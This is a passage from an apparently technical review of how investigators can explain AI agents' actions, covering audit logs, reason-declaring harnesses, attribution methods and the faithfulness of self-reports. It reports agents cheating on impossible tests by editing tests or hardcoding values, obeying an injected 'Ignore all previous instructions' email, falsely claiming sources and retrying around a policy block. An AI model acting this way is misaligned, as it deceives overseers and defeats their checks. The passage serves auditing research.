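This seems good enough for most practical purposes, such as deciding which safeguards an agent needs. It also rules out empty explanations, because a "motive" that covers only one deletion just redescribes that deletion. But Lindsey's worry partly remains. If different circuits control an agent's behavior in different situations, a motive that predicts its shortcuts in programming may not predict what it does with payments. Investigators should therefore state the contexts in which they tested a motive and be cautious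 about applying it elsewhere.

### What to save

Whichever kind of answer investigators want, they usually need to know exactly what information the agent had when it acted, and they often find out too late that nobody recorded it. The table lists the main records to keep, in addition to any that the law requires.

| Record | What is impossible without it |
|---|---|
| The exact context at each step, including whatever the harness dropped when it shortened the context | Establishing what the agent could have been influenced by |
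| The model version and the sampling settings | Rerunning the step with the same system to see how likely the action was |
| Complete tool calls and their results | Tracing a number or a false belief to its origin, or replaying a step that relied on a web page that has since changed |
| Snapshots of the files the agent could change | Restarting from the step, since the files are now as the agent left them |
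| The reasoning text, where the provider exposes it | Seeing how the agent interpreted the situation, or testing whether a sentence it wrote affected what it did next |
| Approvals, refusals and retries | Distinguishing a straightforward action from a second attempt at a blocked one |

The context is hard to save because the harness keeps rebuilding it. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, follow information as it moves between the prompt, the session's history, long-term memory and the outside world, and argue that ordinary logs miss what changes on the way. They cite tests in which programs that shorten an agent's context kept, on average, only 17% of the constraints users had set. Suppose a user told the coding agent never to delete tests, the shortened context left this out, and the agent then deleted one. An investigator would need the full conversation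 to know that the instruction existed, and the shortened context to avoid concluding that the agent ignored it.

Long-term memory loses information in a similar way. When a memory system merges entries, it may keep a claim but drop the source's limits on its use, which makes the claim look more authoritative than it was. Shah and Kathrotia report that this happened in 48 of 49 tested combinations of memory system and model. The refund agent's entry about high scores might have started as a comment about one unusual customer, and an investigator could learn that only from a record of the merging.

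Sometimes even the exact text of the request is not enough to explain a step. To avoid repeating work, the server running a model stores intermediate results for text it has already processed, called the KV cache. If the harness abandons a line of work but the server keeps the cached results, the discarded text can influence the next decision without appearing in the request. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit of seven families of open models in which this changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. Rebuilding the cache fixed all 25. They expect the problem mainly in sessions that keep the cache after abandoning some work, so many systems may never have it. Where it occurs, an investigator would need a record of which cache the server used.

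Many logs list actions without enough detail to reconstruct them. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe a log that records a database call but omits the query and its results. They therefore measure separately how many of the relevant actions a log records and how many of the necessary details it includes for each. In another of their examples, an agent reads customer records and then sends an email. The log leaves out that a policy check blocked an earlier version, that the agent tried again with different wording, and that a person approved the second version. Without those events, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent was getting around the policy, and no one could explain the new wording, which may have been a response to the block.

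Nian and colleagues write the result of a sound audit as

$$V = (s, c, \nu, r, \sigma),$$

where $s$ is the action, $c$ the context in which it happened, $\nu$ the verdict on whether it complied with a policy, $r$ the person or component responsible, and $\sigma$ the protection of the record against tampering. The verdict does not include why the agent chose the action, but much of the evidence for it would also help to answer that question.

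One missing field can make a whole class of policies impossible to check. Let $p$ be a rule such as "this tool requires prior approval", and let $F_p$ be the fields needed to check it. Nian and colleagues show that if the log $\mathcal{L}$ lacks some field in $F_p$ at every step that could have supplied it, then

$$p(\mathcal{L}) = \bot,$$

where $\bot$ means that the log cannot settle whether the agent complied. A log with thousands of tool calls but no approvals is useless for checking this rule. They admit that the proof is simple, but the practical lesson is a good one: developers should decide which questions they may need to answer before they decide what to log.

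The agent must not be able to alter the record. Nian and colleagues rank protection on four levels. At the lowest level, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At the second, the system can add entries but not delete or reorder them. At the third, each entry contains a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text, that links it to the previous entry, so a later change breaks the chain. At the highest, digital signatures let outsiders verify the record without trusting the system that made it. The added delay is not much of an obstacle. A system that checked each tool call and kept signed records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while the model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond.

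Privacy is a more serious difficulty, because a complete record may contain customers' messages, passwords and medical details. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) argues that a full transcript is unnecessary and not always safe, and recommends storing categories, reason codes and hashes. The sample log entry in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) likewise records the model, the agent and policy versions, and a hash of the context. A hash can confirm that a text is the one the agent read, but nobody can recover the text from it. So these compact records may be enough to check whether an action was allowed, but not to rerun it or find out what influenced it. Shah and Kathrotia's compromise is better suited to explanation, because it keeps the full text in encrypted or restricted storage and puts only hashes in the log.

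### Making the agent state its reason

Even a complete list of commands can leave an agent's purpose unclear. Suppose an agent that has to make some failing tests pass disables one line of a test file and reruns the tests. It may have been trying to find the fault, or it may have switched off a check it could not satisfy. In *EPISTEME*, Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026) built a harness that blocks a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer) until the agent has declared the type of act and its reason for doing it.

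The agent assigns the command one of seven types and gives a reason in free text of at least 20 characters. Collecting information, testing a hypothesis and verifying finished work should leave everything unchanged, while setting up, making a lasting change, reverting and cleaning up may alter files. After running the command, the harness compares the files with their earlier state and records any contradiction, such as a file changed by a command that the agent declared read-only. The harness writes all this to a journal that the agent cannot access.

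Bobadilla and colleagues tested the harness on ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the written specification. An agent can pass only by cheating, either by editing the tests or by tailoring its code to them. Qwen3-235B and Mistral Large 3 cheated in 49 of 400 completed runs. Two human raters judged that the stated reasons disclosed the cheating in 44 of those 49 runs (90%). One agent wrote that it was adding a "hardcoded lookup table of expected values to pass the unit tests".

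The automatic check contributed little. It found contradictions in three runs, and in all three the agents had already disclosed the cheating in their reasons. Agents mostly changed code with file-editing tools. The harness assigns the type for those tools itself, so there was no declaration to contradict. In three of the five undetected cheating runs, the agent edited a test and gave a reason that only described the problem, such as "The test expecting 0 is incorrect." That was probably true, since the benchmark's tests were faulty by design, but it didn't reveal what the agent was about to do.

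The 90% figure shows that when the harness prompted these two models for a reason, they usually wrote one that revealed the cheating. It does not show how many cheats the method would catch if an agent tried to hide them, because such an agent could write a harmless-sounding reason. Bobadilla and colleagues also rated the reasons only in runs they already knew involved cheating, so they can't say how often a reviewer would wrongly suspect a run without cheating.

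Asking for a reason can also change what the agent does. *OverAct* (2026) tested requiring a model to tie each planned tool call to specific words in the user's request. This reduced excess tool use by 28%, although the reduction shrank to 18% in a small trial with reworded tool descriptions, and DeepSeek-v3 made more calls. An investigator who adds such a requirement after an incident to understand it is no longer studying quite the same agent.

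Other designs check what the agent claims. In *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, a server compares the claims in the agent's explanation with evidence it holds independently, such as the current policy and a trusted description of the tool, before it decides how to handle the call. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) similarly proposes that an auditor compare the justifications trading agents publish with the trades they made. These checks can expose a false claim, but they cannot establish that a true claim is the reason the agent acted. If the airline's agent cites the cancellation policy, a server can confirm that the policy allows the cancellation, but the agent might have cancelled the booking even without that policy.

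## Tracing an action to what the agent had read

A long run may contain a hundred messages and tool results, and action attribution identifies the few that an investigator needs to examine. Most methods score each part of the history by changing what the model can read and measuring how much the probability of the action changes.

### Revealing the history piece by piece

Qian and colleagues first cut the trajectory into components. Each component is one thing the agent received or did, such as a user message, a retrieved memory, a thought, a tool call or a tool result. They give the model only the first component and compute how probable the recorded action would be at that point. Then they do the same with the first two components, the first three, and so on up to the action. If $a$ is the action and $C_1, \dots, C_i$ are the first $i$ components, they compute

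$$\psi_i = \log p(a \mid C_1, \dots, C_i)$$

and score each component by its gain, the change it makes when it arrives:

$$g_i = \psi_i - \psi_{i-1}.$$

The model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) in the recorded action, given everything before it, without generating any new text. The logarithms of these probabilities add up to $\psi_i$.

For the refund agent, the calculation might look like this. The numbers are invented.

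| Component revealed | $\psi_i$ | Gain $g_i$ |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's instructions | −14.0 | none |
| The customer's question about the parcel | −13.2 | 0.8 |
| The memory entry about high scores | −5.1 | 8.1 |
| The order record | −4.6 | 0.5 |

Because these are natural logarithms, a gain of 8.1 means the memory entry made the refund about 3,300 times as probable. The customer's question roughly doubled the probability, and the order record raised it by about two thirds. The memory entry is therefore the component to look at more closely. The shop's instructions have no gain value because nothing comes before them, so this stage cannot show whether they contributed.

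Although the agent did issue the refund, its probability is only about 1% ($e^{-4.6}$) even with the whole history revealed. This is because $\psi_i$ measures the probability of the exact recorded text, and the agent could have worded the same refund in many ways. If the refund call contains the order number, the order record also produces a gain just by supplying that number, whether or not it influenced the decision to give a refund. Qian and colleagues suggest that other measures could replace the log-probability, such as the similarity in meaning between the history and the action, but they did not test any.

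### Scoring the sentences

A high-scoring component may be a long email or a page of search results, so Qian and colleagues then score the sentences inside it. Let $P_i$ be the history up to and including the component, and $s$ one of its sentences. The Drop score measures how much less probable the action becomes without the sentence:

$$\text{Drop}(s) = \log p(a \mid P_i) - \log p(a \mid P_i \setminus s).$$

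The Hold score measures how much of the action's probability remains when the model has only that sentence:

$$\text{Hold}(s) = \log p(a \mid s) - \log p(a \mid P_i).$$

A high Drop suggests that the sentence was necessary for the action, and a high Hold that it was sufficient. The final score is their sum. Both scores come from earlier work by Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, who used them to train models to cite their sources, and who pointed out that the full-history terms cancel:

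$$\text{Drop}(s) + \text{Hold}(s) = \log p(a \mid s) - \log p(a \mid P_i \setminus s).$$

The sum therefore compares the sentence on its own with everything except the sentence. Suppose the refund agent's memory entry has two sentences. The log-probability of the refund given the history up to that entry is still −5.1. The other numbers are again invented.

| Sentence | $\log p$ without it | $\log p$ with it alone | Drop | Hold | Sum |
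|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Past refunds earned high scores." | −12.6 | −9.0 | 7.5 | −3.9 | 3.6 |
| "This customer likes short replies." | −5.3 | −15.1 | 0.2 | −10.0 | −9.8 |

The sentence about high scores ranks far above the others. One detail of Hold is questionable, though. The formula that Qian and colleagues give leaves only a single sentence in the context, while Chuang and colleagues always kept the user's question there too. Few actions are probable given one sentence, and the probability a model assigns to a refund call may not mean much when the context includes no customer and no tools.

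### The test on eight trajectories

Qian and colleagues tried the method on eight trajectories, seven they designed themselves and one from GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model, produced all eight and also computed the scores from its own probabilities. Four of the trajectories showed ordinary good behaviour, such as reading a price list and adding up the total correctly.

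The other four showed undesirable behavior. In one, an agent read an email containing the words "Ignore all previous instructions" and sent private data to a stranger. The email was the highest-scoring component, and the injected instruction was the highest-scoring sentence. In another, an agent searched for a report, failed to find it, said it had found "alternative sources", and wrote a training manual on the report's findings. The highest score went to the user's original request, which had described those findings in detail. This score is useful evidence against the agent's claim about its sources, which the final answer alone would not have provided.

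Five annotators marked the sentences they thought most likely to have contributed to each action, and only sentences that all five marked counted as correct. The top-scoring sentence was correct 94% of the time. The two main alternatives, described in the next part, each reached 81%.

This is a small lead. The exact figures, 0.9375 and 0.8125, are 15/16 and 13/16, so the comparison probably rests on about 16 scored components and a difference of two. With 15 successes in 16 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to nearly 100%. Requiring all five annotators to agree also favours obvious sentences, such as an injected command. The test covered only the scoring of sentences, so the only evidence that the gains pick out the right component is the eight case descriptions. The method can therefore find an obvious cause in a fairly simple run, but the test provides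 little evidence about long runs or subtle causes.

### Removing pieces and reading gradients

Leave-one-out is the simplest alternative. It starts from the full history $H$, removes one component, and measures how far the log-probability of the action falls:

$$\ell_i = \log p(a \mid H) - \log p(a \mid H \setminus C_i).$$

Drop is the same calculation for a sentence, except that it omits everything that came after the component. A gain measures what a component added when it arrived, while leave-one-out measures what the action would lose without that component, given the rest of the history. Leave-one-out needs a separate model run for each component, which is slow when there are hundreds.

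Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, reduced that cost by removing many pieces at once. Their method creates random versions of the context, each of which keeps any given sentence with a probability of one half. It computes the probability of the original answer for every version and fits a linear model to the results:

$$\log\frac{p(v)}{1-p(v)} \approx b + \sum_j w_j v_j.$$

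Here $v_j$ is 1 if sentence $j$ is present and 0 if it isn't, $p(v)$ is the probability of the answer for that version, and $b$ is a constant. The weight $w_j$ is the sentence's score. The fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero, on the assumption that only a few sentences matter, so it can use far fewer versions than there are sentences. In one example, 32 versions were enough for a context of 98 sentences. In tests on contexts containing planted instructions, ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. These results are for single answers to questions about a text, not steps in an agent's run.

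Gradient saliency scores each token without removing any text. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the gradient measures how much a tiny change in those numbers would change the log-probability of the action. One backward pass through the network scores every token. This is fast, but it requires access to the model's weights and a lot of memory. Qian and colleagues ran out of memory on their longer cases. A token can also have a large gradient because it is part of the formatting around the action, even if it has nothing to do with the reasons for the action.

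Chen and colleagues compared gains with leave-one-out on 1,349 of their trajectories. The table shows how often each method ranked the labelled primary cause first.

| Action to explain | Trajectories | Gains | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful action | 409 | 62.1% | 37.2% |
| Unsafe action | 531 | 34.1% | 54.1% |
| Refusal | 409 | 15.4% | 69.7% |
| All | 1,349 | 36.9% | 53.7% |

Leave-one-out did better than gains overall but much worse on useful actions. In 117 of the useful runs, only the standing instructions and the user's request came before the action, and both methods were always right. In the other 292, gains found the cause 46.9% of the time and leave-one-out only 12.0%. A likely reason is that the agent's later thoughts and tool results repeat much of the user's request, so removing the request makes little difference when the rest of the run is still there, even though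 revealing it makes a large one.

This explanation only partly fits refusals. Half of them came directly after the component that caused them, so nothing had repeated it yet, and leave-one-out found 94.6% of those causes. When other components came in between, it found 44.6%. But gains found only 18.0% of causes even when the cause came directly before the refusal, and repetition can't explain that.

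Some attackers prepare over several messages, for example by building up a false pretext before they ask for a password. In the unsafe runs, gains recovered about twice as many of these preparatory steps as leave-one-out in two of the three sources of trajectories. Leave-one-out was better in all three at recovering the steps by which the agent then carried out the harmful action. An investigator who can run both methods should probably do so, and treat a disagreement between them as a reason to look for repeated causes or causes that act together.

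### Asking about one aspect of an action

None of these methods takes account of the investigator's question, so a single ranking has to cover, for example, both the decision to cancel a reservation and the reservation number, even if they came from different places. Liu and colleagues therefore add the question as an input. To handle cases where the acting model is available only through a paid service that does not expose its weights, they use proxy models, which are small open models that analyse the trajectory in its place.

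The method has four steps:

1. A template turns the question into an alternative action. For a question about where a number came from, the alternative is to act without committing to that number. For a question about company policy, it is to hold off and continue meeting any conditions that the policy sets.
2. The proxy reads the history, followed by a multiple-choice question about what the assistant should do next. One option is the recorded action and the other is the alternative. The method computes how strongly the proxy favours the recorded action, swaps the labels A and B, and averages the two results into a single number, $J$.
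3. A backward pass measures how sensitive $J$ is to each token in the history.
4. The method increases the scores of tokens whose meaning is close to that of the question.

If $e_i$ is the list of numbers that represents token $i$, and $R_i$ is the similarity between that token and the question, the token's score is

$$w_i = \lVert \nabla_{e_i} J \rVert_1 \cdot \exp(R_i/\lambda).$$

The first factor is the size of the gradient. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two factors, with relevance to the question dominating when it is small and the gradient dominating when it is large. Liu and colleagues tuned it separately for each proxy. To score a whole message or tool result, they add up its tokens' scores and divide by the square root of the number of tokens, so that long texts don't rank highest just because of their length.

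For the refund agent, an investigator could ask which policy justified the refund and then where the amount came from. Each question would have its own alternative, gradients and ranking.

In a test on 40 trajectories, Liu and colleagues kept the history and the action the same, changed only the question, and found that the rankings changed with it. They measured the rankings by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right source always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The original question scored 0.67, and a vague question such as "Which visible step is the source of the target action?" scored 0.51. A question about a different aspect of the action scored 0.36 against the original question's correct source and 0.70 against its own.

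The complete system uses three proxies with two to three billion parameters each. If all three rank the same source first, which happened for 38% of the questions, the system accepts it. Otherwise, another small model chooses among the sources that at least one proxy ranked in its top three.

### Results on A³Bench

Liu and colleagues built A³Bench to test this approach. It contains 1,396 questions about agents' actions in simulated customer service and office tasks, divided almost equally among four kinds:

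- Policy basis: which rule governed the action?
- Parameter provenance: where did a value in the action come from?
- Failure propagation: how did an earlier failure lead to the action?
- Unsafe behaviour: what led the agent to do something harmful?

GPT-5.6 drafted the labels and people checked them. Half of the questions have at least 23 steps of history, most of which are irrelevant to the answer.

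The system named the right source for 64.5% of the 1,041 questions in the main test (95% confidence interval 61.2 to 67.8%). Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the large models that Liu and colleagues prompted directly, did so for 60.4% (57.3 to 63.6%). The intervals overlap, and the large models tested were not the newest, so a current one might well do better. The results for each kind of question are more informative.

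| Kind of question | Liu and colleagues' system | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy basis | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Parameter provenance | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| Failure propagation | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Unsafe behaviour | 94.8% | 98.8% |

The system is much better at finding the rule behind an action than at finding where a value came from. In 73.3% of the cases where it got a value's origin wrong, it had picked a later mention of the same value. In one run, a customer asked an agent to take a new address from the order history. The postcode first appeared in a tool result at step 12, and the agent used it to update an order at step 17 and the customer's account at step 18. When asked where the postcode in the account update came from, the system named step 17 instead of step 12. A gradient can show that the postcode matters, but not where it first appeared. To find where a value came from,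 an auditor would do better to ask a large model, or simply search the log for the value's first appearance.

The system's main advantage is that it needs less time, money and computation. It took 7.4 seconds per question on a single A100 graphics processor, compared with 14.1 seconds for Sonnet 4.6 and 10.5 for GPT-4.1, the fastest of the large commercial models. These times come from different hardware, so the comparison is rough. The small models also incur no fee per question. Each proxy needs just two forward passes and one backward pass through the network, while leave-one-out needed about 41 forward passes per question and ContextCite needed 64.

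In the same study, a method called PrefixDelta ranked the right source first for 25.9% of the questions with one proxy, 6.5% with another and 0.1% with the third, while leave-one-out did so for between 32 and 45%. According to the paper's appendix, PrefixDelta is the piece-by-piece stage of Qian and colleagues' method. The scores are limited evidence against the full method, because PrefixDelta omits the sentence stage and ran on small proxies, whereas Qian and colleagues used the 70-billion-parameter model that had taken the action. The benchmark also suits the method poorly. Like the original method and leave-one-out, PrefixDelta doesn't take the auditor's question as input, so it could produce only one ranking for each action, whatever the question.

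The 0.1% figure probably also has a simpler cause. With that proxy, PrefixDelta ranked the right source in its top three 41.9% of the time, so something else must have ranked first in nearly every run. That may have been a component near the start, since almost any action becomes more probable once the model has some context. The result is a good reason not to use raw gains from a small proxy, but it doesn't show how the full method would perform with access to the acting model.

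### Where the scores go wrong

Leave-one-out can miss a cause that is repeated in what the agent read. Suppose two notes in the refund agent's memory both say that refunds earn high scores, and either would be enough to produce the refund. With invented numbers, the log-probability of the refund is −2.0 with both notes, −2.1 with only one and −9.0 with neither. Removing either note alone lowers the log-probability by only 0.1, so an investigator using leave-one-out might conclude that neither mattered, although removing both would lower it by 7.0. Philosophers have a similar difficulty with events that have several sufficient causes.

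The other methods handle this case differently. Gains give 6.9 to the note that the agent read first and 0.1 to the other. ContextCite, which often removes both notes together, gives each about 3.5. But Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect ContextCite's linear model to fail when many sentences contain the same information. With five such notes, each would make a difference only in the one in sixteen random versions where the other four were missing, so each note's score would fall to about 0.4.

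Hold works better with repetition because each note is sufficient by itself. Suppose the model always keeps the customer's question, as in Chuang and colleagues' version, and nothing else in the history affects the refund. The sum of Drop and Hold is then 0 for each of the two notes and −7.0 for an irrelevant sentence, so the notes rank at the top even though their Drop is close to zero. This may partly explain why Drop and Hold together did slightly better than leave-one-out in Qian and colleagues' test.

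When two pieces of text work only in combination, the share of the credit each gets from its gain in log-probability depends on the order in which the model sees them. Suppose the refund agent reads a staff guide that says to repeat whatever has earned high scores, and then reads the memory entry saying that refunds earned them. In this invented case, the action's log-probability is −14.0 with neither text, −13.8 with the guide alone, −13.7 with the memory entry alone and −5.0 with both.

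| Method | Staff guide | Memory entry |
|---|---|---|
| Gains, guide first | 0.2 | 8.8 |
| Gains, memory entry first | 8.7 | 0.3 |
| Leave-one-out | 8.7 | 8.8 |
| Average over both orders | 4.45 | 4.55 |

Gains follow the order the agent read the texts in. That order is not arbitrary, but reading the memory entry second doesn't make it more responsible for the refund than the guide. The Shapley value treats the two texts fairly by averaging the gains over all orders. Computing it exactly becomes impractical for long histories, because each added piece doubles the number of combinations. If the shop just wants to prevent such refunds, leave-one-out gives the most useful answer here, since changing either text would work.

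The agent's own reasoning also complicates attribution, because a thought such as "I'll offer a refund" can lead to the action even without the memory entry that prompted it. Leave-one-out then gives the thought a high score and the entry a low one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe the same problem with the answer "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The age depends on a document that gives the year of birth, but the model can work it out from its previous sentence, so the document may get no credit.

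Gains are less vulnerable because they score the memory entry before the model sees the thought. They can still give most of the credit to the agent's own words. One of Qian and colleagues' agents was a fitness coach whose user had reported a knee injury. When the user later wanted to train again, the coach recommended gentle exercises, and the highest-scoring component was the coach's earlier reply about the injury. Qian and colleagues reasonably count this as a correct explanation, but it omits the user's report, which had led to that reply. An investigator can trace the reply back to the report by running the attribution again with the reply as the action to explain.

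Removing text can also change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a sentence about where John lives, followed by one about where Charlie lives and a third that begins with "He", meaning Charlie. Without the middle sentence, "He" would mean John. In an agent's run, removing a tool call but keeping its result leaves the model with data that has no apparent source. Revealing the history piece by piece can also produce odd text, because the model has to assign a probability to a refund before any customer has written. Some of the change in probability may then come from how odd the text is.

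Scores also depend on which model computes them. *AgentDoG* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) applies Qian and colleagues' method to an agent that had to send money to a contact named Zhang Wei. The agent found three people with that name, assumed that the user meant a coworker, and paid him. A small model trained on safety tasks and the same model without that training gave the same two components the highest scores, but the third-highest differed. With the safety-trained model, it was the thought in which the agent made its assumption, and with the other model, it was the message confirming the payment.

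*AgentDoG* treats the thought as the right answer, but it defines the action to explain as the last one in the trajectory. Here, that was a message telling the user that the money had been sent, and the confirmation is a good reason for that message. Someone who wanted to know why the agent chose the coworker would need to make the payment the target. This is only one case, but it shows that both the scoring model and the choice of target can change the result.

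The most serious limitation is that the accuracy figures in all three agent studies measure agreement with labels from people or language models who read the trajectory and judged what had led to the action. None of the labels came from changing the history and letting the agent act again. A reader will naturally pick the sentence that would have been a good reason for the action, but that may not be what caused it. Readers may also disagree. Reviewers of A³Bench flagged 246 of the 1,396 questions (17.6%) because another source was also plausible, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some of their trajectories allow more than one explanation.

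Some of the runs in A³Bench used Qwen3.5-9B as the acting model. Because it is an open model, Liu and colleagues could compare its gradients with those of other models. Two Granite models were much less likely to take the same actions as Qwen3.5-9B, yet their gradients were better at finding the labelled sources. Liu and colleagues conclude that a good proxy does not need to behave like the acting model. But if the labels recorded what had caused the actions, the acting model's own gradients should have had an advantage. The result makes more sense if the labels record what looks relevant, because a model can identify a relevant passage even if it would have acted differently. This fits Liu and colleagues' description of their traces as evidence in the visible history, not causes inside the model.

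Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested their scores without labels. They removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the probability of the answer fell, and they checked whether the scores predicted the effect of removing random groups of sentences. An investigator can run the second test on a single action by setting aside a few random removals and comparing their predicted effects with the real ones. If the predictions are poor, the ranking is unreliable for that action, even if the top sentence looks sensible.

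## What the agent says about its own reasons

An investigator can also read what the agent wrote about a step, or ask the agent about it. This takes little effort and gives an answer in plain language, but the agent generates that answer in the same way as any other text. Self-reports come in three kinds: the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts; an explanation requested after the step; and the agent's answer to a question asked during its run.

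### How an agent produces each kind

An agent's chain of thought comes before its action, so it can help cause the action, unlike an explanation written afterwards. But the model may have settled on the action before it wrote any reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), researchers could predict a model's final answer from its internal activity before the reasoning began. When they pushed that activity towards a wrong answer, the model sometimes invented facts to support that answer, and sometimes gave it after reasoning that didn't support it.

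*Project Ariadne* (2026) describes an agent that had to start its reasoning from the premise that humans do not cause climate change. It still reached almost the same answer as before (a similarity of 0.97). The paper concludes that the agent used its reasoning only to justify an answer it already had. One case is weak evidence, and an agent that corrects a false premise halfway through may be reasoning well.

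To ask an agent why it took a step, someone adds a question to the end of its transcript. The model reads the transcript and writes a likely answer, much as another model could. It does not look up a log of its decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs, but this may be too strong. If the model and the text are unchanged, reading the transcript recreates the internal activity that preceded the action, so the model could in principle draw on something an outsider lacks. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether models do this. Any such advantage shrinks if the harness has since shortened the context.

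An agent asked for its reasons in the middle of a run still has its context intact. Bobadilla and colleagues built a harness that asks for reasons this way. But the question and the reply stay in the history, where they can change what the agent does next.

### People have the same difficulty

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed experiments in which psychologists knew what had influenced people and could compare it with the people's own explanations. In the best-known case, shoppers compared articles of clothing laid out in a row and chose the rightmost one about four times as often as the leftmost, whichever article was there. They said they chose by the quality of the fabric, and none mentioned the position. In another experiment, people wrote essays against their own opinions and came to agree with the essays. When asked what they had thought a week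 earlier, they reported their new opinion.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their own responses by judging what would plausibly cause them, rather than by observing their own thinking. On this account, an explanation is right when the real influence is noticeable and a plausible cause of the response, and wrong otherwise.

Language models can make a similar mistake. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, asked Qwen3-8B to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and its chain of thought gave the show's popularity as the reason. The show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 runs.

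If agents resemble people in this respect, the refund agent will probably cite the late parcel rather than the memory entry. An agent that obeyed a command hidden in an email is more likely to name the real cause, because the command stands out and obviously fits the action.

*Telling Just What We Know*, a 2025 reply by a philosopher, argues that the clothing case does not discredit introspection, because researchers tested whether people knew the causes of their decision-making, while the proper target of introspection is the process itself. Even if that is right, it doesn't help someone investigating an agent, who wants to know the cause.

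### Planted hints

Early tests of chains of thought needed a known cause, so researchers planted one. In 2023, Turpin, Michael and colleagues added cues that pushed a model towards a particular answer and checked whether its reasoning mentioned them. The same year, Lanham, Chen and colleagues altered the reasoning itself to see whether the answer changed. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues gave hints to newer models that reason at length before answering. *Mind the GAP* (2026) reports that when those models used a hint, they mentioned it less than 20% of the time.

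Karvonen and colleagues ran a careful version of the hint test. They added a cue to multiple-choice exam questions, such as a professor's opinion or a tick beside one option, and sampled the model ten times with the cue and ten times without it. They counted the cue as having mattered if it raised the rate of the suggested answer by at least 50 percentage points, and as having made no difference if it changed the rate by 15 points or less. They then showed the model its own answer and asked about it in two ways. The table shows how often the model attributed the answer to the cue.

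| Model | Question | Cue had mattered | Cue had made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | "Why did you answer X?" | 9% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Would your answer change without the hint? | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | "Why did you answer X?" | 38% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Would your answer change without the hint? | 19% | 1% |

The small model's explanations almost never cited the cue as a reason in response to an open question and almost always did in response to a direct question about it, so the conclusion would have depended on which question was asked. The large model's explanations were more informative. When they cited the cue, they were usually right, but they usually left out cues that had changed its answer. An agent's explanation is therefore more reliable when it cites a cue than when it leaves one out.

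Hint tests work only on models that are misled by the hints, and stronger models increasingly aren't, so the tests will become less useful. This was one reason for developing a different kind of test.

### Do explanations help to predict the model?

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. Suppose a model decides that a patient probably has heart disease and explains that the patient's age was important. An observer who reads this should be better at guessing the model's answer for a younger patient.

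The test has four steps:

1. A model answers a yes-or-no question about a case and explains its answer.
2. The researchers take a second case from the same dataset that differs in at most two features.
3. Another model, the predictor, guesses what the first model will answer in the second case, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the second case, which shows whether each guess was right.

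If $A_{\text{without}}$ and $A_{\text{with}}$ are the shares of correct guesses, the normalized simulatability gain is

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}.$$

The denominator is the share of guesses that were wrong without the explanations, so NSG measures how much of the possible improvement the explanations achieved. Suppose the refund agent says that it gives refunds when a parcel is more than a week late, and a predictor guesses the agent's action in 100 altered conversations. The predictor gets 70 right without the explanation and 79 with it. That is a gain of 9 percentage points out of a possible 30, so NSG is 30%. A rise from 90 to 93 would also give 30%, because it removes the same share of the errors. If the explanation misled the predictor and its score fell from 70 to 64, NSG would be −20%.

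Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, employment, income, marketing and moral dilemmas. Every model's explanations made predictions more accurate, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points when averaged over five predictors. NSG ranged from 11 to 37%, so explanations from the best models corrected about a third of the wrong guesses.

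The explanations also left about two thirds of the errors uncorrected. Some of those errors were unavoidable because the models' own answers varied between runs. For Qwen3-32B, a perfect predictor could have reached an NSG of 78%, but the explanations achieved only 36%. NSG also varied widely by subject, averaging 43% on diabetes cases and 6% on moral dilemmas.

Depending on the model, 5 to 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors guessed wrong. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, killing the men. Anyone who believed the stated principle would have expected it to go straight again.

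### Is the model explaining itself?

An explanation can help a predictor even if the model that wrote it used no special knowledge of itself. For example, a reader who learns from an explanation that chest pain during exercise suggests heart disease can better predict how most models will judge such patients. Mayne and colleagues tested for this by replacing each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The substitutes lowered NSG in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves.

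The difference is consistent but small. For Claude 4.5, NSG was 30.2% with the models' own explanations and 28.0% with other models' explanations. Across the five families, other models' explanations gave about nine tenths of the benefit. Another capable model that had seen the case and the answer could therefore have written most of what made the explanations useful.

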